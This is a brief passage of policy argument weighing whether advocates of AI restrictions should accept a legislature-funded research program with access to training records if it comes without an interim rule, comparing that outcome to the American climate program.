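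The objection is strongest if a legislature pays for the research but drops the interim rule. The program would then resemble the American climate program, which had to produce reports but could not make anyone act on them. People who want restrictions should reject that deal if they could otherwise win a useful rule. If no such rule has a realistic chance of passing, a program with legal access to training records would still be worth having, as long as supporters don't promise to wait for its results.
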